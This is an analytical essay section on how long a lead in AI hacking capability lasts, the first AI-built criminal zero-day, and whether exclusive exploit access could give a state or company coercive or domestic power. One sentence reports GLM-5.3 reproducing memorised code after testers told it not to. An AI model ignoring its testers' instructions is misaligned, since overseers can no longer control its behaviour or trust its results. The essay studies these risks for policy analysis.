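
### How quickly others follow

The best public evidence on how long a lead lasts comes from comparing open-weight models with closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI tested each model on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks, then matched it to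 the older closed model with the nearest score. CAISI also judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released in February.

AISI warned that the result didn't predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Within weeks, on 14 August, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of extra safety work because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

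In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Anthropic's own Mythos Preview did so in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). A difference of six could easily be chance. Anthropic has an interest in showing that Chinese models are dangerous, but also in showing that its own are better.

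Other estimates of the gap differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives the American government's estimate.

| Model and test | Estimated lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, separate hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
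| GLM-5.2, simulated networks | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3, US government assessment | about 4 months | The Straits Times |
| GLM-5.3, combined index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.3, complete exploits on ExploitBench | about 5 months to near equality with Mythos Preview | Kumari |

These figures don't show a clear trend since 2025, and they may overstate the open models' abilities. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the testers had told it not to, which would help it with the already published flaws in ExploitBench but not with zero-days. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 attack scenarios, compared with 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra in a similar but not identical test. However, Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser's script engine and to chain them into an exploit that could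 read any file on the computer of someone who opened a malicious web page. Skilled people guided the model, but intelligence agencies also have skilled people.

A holder might hope to lengthen its lead by never releasing its model, so that imitators have no answers to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers some support for this. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did well on general benchmarks but poorly on ExploitBench in July. The Decoder suggests that its developer trained it on Claude's answers, and that Anthropic's filters had kept offensive hacking out of them. If so, withholding answers about hacking held that developer back, but another Chinese company closed much of the gap a month later.

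The ability to find flaws has spread faster than the ability to exploit them. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports that by the end of June, tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal had put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at targeted vulnerability detection. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4, less than half of Mythos Preview's score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported in November that two Chinese open models matched or beat five American ones at finding planted flaws in web applications. The test didn't include the best American models, and planted flaws are easier to find than real ones. Still, this pattern is bad for the holder of a superior AI, because defenders can repair the flaws they find without being able to exploit them.

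All these lags compare one country's public models with another's, and a single company's lead is shorter. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and matched it on some tests, though not at building exploits. But a holder's real lead may be longer than any public figure, because it begins when the model works inside the laboratory. Launch partners, for example, were using Mythos Preview in March, before Anthropic announced it.

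### A criminal zero-day in May

The first known zero-day exploit that attackers seem to have built with AI came from criminals rather than a state. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 11 May 2026, describes how they had planned to attack many organisations through a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The exploit got around the tool's two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google told the tool's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

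Google inferred with high confidence that AI was used, because the code had the tidy layout and explanatory notes typical of a language model and cited a severity score that didn't exist. Google can't identify the model but doesn't believe it was Gemini. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that fuzzers tend to miss. The find was modest because an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

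A flaw of that grade would add little to a state's stockpile. But it shows that, about a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people without the best model could already use AI to find something the software's maker had missed. A holder's rivals are already looking for flaws, before anyone has published a model equal to the holder's. The same report describes APT45, a North Korean group, sending a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. It also describes other attackers giving a model 85,000 old vulnerability reports to make it search more like an expert.

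### A constant lead and a growing one

The holder of a superior AI can keep a six-month lead for longer than six months by continuing to improve its models. When a rival matches the holder's April model in September, the holder may already have a better one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. As long as the rival stays half a year behind, the holder always knows of some vulnerabilities that the rival hasn't found, though which ones they are changes over time.

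The Cipher Brief argues that the side which adopts AI faster holds an advantage that widens "in powers of two every four months". But the ratio between the two sides' abilities widens only if the leader improves faster than the follower. If ability doubles every four months for everybody, the leader stays twice as capable as a rival four months behind and about 3.4 times as capable as one seven months behind.

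Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this once AI does most of the work of AI research. No public evidence on AI hacking skill shows it happening yet. AISI's two measurements show the gap narrowing, and the estimates for GLM-5.3 fall within or below the range AISI measured in 2025. But a developer whose lead had begun to grow might keep its best model inside the company, where outside tests would miss it.

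### Entering many networks without being noticed

A decisive advantage requires access that is broad, quick and secret at once, and each of these makes the others harder to achieve. If every intrusion has an independent 1% chance of exposure, a holder that enters ten networks has a 90% chance of avoiding exposure entirely. That chance falls to 37% with 100 networks and to almost zero with 1,000. The SVR similarly reduced its risk of exposure after the SolarWinds break-in by limiting how many networks it entered.

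A large stock of flaws helps the holder keep its access. If it uses a different flaw in each network, the discovery of one intrusion need not end the others, whereas an agency with a single exploit could lose all its access to one patch. The protection is incomplete, because investigators also trace attackers through their servers, habits and payloads, and a government that finds one intruder in its defence ministry will look for more.

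Attacking many targets also takes labour. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits, but it notes that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection still take time and resources. AI can do more of this work than it could a year ago. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a thousand such attacks would cost $168,000. But that network had no security team, and models have improved least at evading detection. Nobody has publicly tested whether a model can keep access to hundreds of defended networks for months.

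Buchanan treats whether governments will adapt to the new tools as a separate question, and according to The Cipher Brief, defenders are limited by their "institutional capacity for change". The holder of a superior AI faces the same limit. Cyber Command typically takes weeks or months over an operation, which would use up much of a short lead even if exploits were available on the first day.

### Repair, resilience and retaliation

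Defenders can limit the holder's advantage without finding the same flaws. Sabotage achieves much less against a network that can be restored from backups within a day, and when Russian hackers wiped Kyivstar, Ukraine's armed forces carried on with other systems. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay for this kind of resilience over attempts to keep AI in a few hands. Neither the essay, which predates Mythos Preview, nor Narayanan's later remark to Mounk addresses a state that deliberately keeps its tool to itself and wants no wider effect. Their argument is stronger about what targets can do, since backups, spare equipment and old-fashioned radios help even against flaws the defenders haven't found.

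A target can also retaliate without hacking. The first strike in RAND's example disables the enemy's cyber forces, which would leave its missiles, aircraft and submarines intact. Britain's missile submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the government has been destroyed, so a captain can act even if every computer in London has failed.

To disarm a nuclear state, the holder would have to disable all of that state's nuclear weapons. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines and the holder can disable each with 95% probability, which is far better than anyone has shown. The chance that at least one can still fire is about 40%. The holder could never rehearse the attack on the real launch systems. A rival that found intruders in its nuclear command network might also conclude that a strike was coming and launch first.

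Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act earlier still. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that sees another about to dominate through AI would sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by bombing its data centres. A nuclear state can easily make this threat without an equal model, but it has to notice the other's lead. Large data centres are easy to see, but from outside they look the same whether the model in them is two months ahead or two years, and a stockpile of flaws can't be seen at all. A holder careful enough to keep its access secret might also avoid provoking anyone, but it would then be spying, as it did before, and not using its advantage to coerce others.

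The comparison in Schneider's conversation was with the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for four years after 1945. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, during that monopoly. The monopoly presumably made Soviet leaders more careful, but it didn't let Washington control what they did, even though everyone had seen what the bomb could do. A holder of secret exploits would have to make threats without such a demonstration, and states have rarely won concessions by hacking.

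### What six months could accomplish

Schneider also compared sole possession of Mythos to the "happy times" of Germany's submarines in 1942. In about seven months they sank some 600 ships along the American coast, because the United States had not yet organised convoys there. The Americans then adopted convoys, and by mid-1943 the submarines were losing the Atlantic. A lead in hacking might likewise allow great damage while defenders are unprepared, then mostly disappear.

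A six-month lead is about 182 days. In the earlier invented schedule, the port operation took 200 days, or 179 with exploits built in a day, so an agency that sped up only exploit building would finish about three days before its lead ended. At the fastest pace in that example, 79 days per operation, a team could complete two operations within the lead. Ten teams could enter 20 networks, which would be an excellent year for an espionage service but very far from open access to a country.

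The count would be much higher if models ran the operations themselves, or if the agency had already studied its targets and lacked only a way in. The second condition is realistic for a service such as the NSA, which already uses Mythos, according to the Financial Times. An agency with a long list of targets it had never managed to enter might use six months of good exploits to get into many of them at once.

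That access could outlast the lead. A patch closes the original flaw but doesn't remove an intruder already inside, and Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years. Suppose a holder left hidden ways back into 200 networks and defenders found half of those remaining each year. After three years, the holder could still get into 25 networks. The most important unknown for this version of the argument may be whether defenders with equally good models would find the hidden access much faster.

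Six months would be much less useful for sabotaging machinery, which took Stuxnet's makers years. It would also be too short to change a rival's factories, army or system of government. To turn its brief access into lasting power, the holder would need other means, such as a war it was already prepared to fight.

### A holder inside its own country

Nuclear weapons and rival armies do not protect against a holder who wants power at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, describes how a few people could use AI to take over a state. One danger it identifies is that a head of government or the leaders of an AI company could have exclusive access to systems for hacking, planning and weapons design that nobody else in the country could match. Coups usually need the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of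 whom may refuse, and AI could reduce the number needed.

The closest evidence on whether hacking can keep a government in power comes from spyware. Poland's governing party lost power despite the government's use of Pegasus. A head of government with a much better tool could watch every judge, general and editor instead of a few hundred people, and might learn of resistance before it had organised. No government is known to have tried this with AI-found flaws, so whether it would help one stay in power is a guess.

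A company would find it harder than a government to gain lasting power. Authorities where its data centres are located could send in police or cut off the electricity, and its staff might reveal the plan. It would also have to act before other companies had equal models. Anthropic's lead in 2026 was weeks on some tests and months on others. A government and a company acting together in secret would be more worrying, because the government, which should stop the misuse, would be taking part in it. Executive Order 14409 allows the American government 30 days of early access for defensive purposes. That is a short period, but it gives the government an exclusive lead that the public can't easily inspect.

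Forethought proposes spreading access to the strongest systems across several institutions that can check one another, such as different branches of government. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to keeping AI in a few hands, because it concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Courts, legislators and independent auditors could have access to a model that isn't public, so spreading access doesn't require giving the model to criminals like those Google caught in May. But each additional institution adds people who could leak or misuse it.
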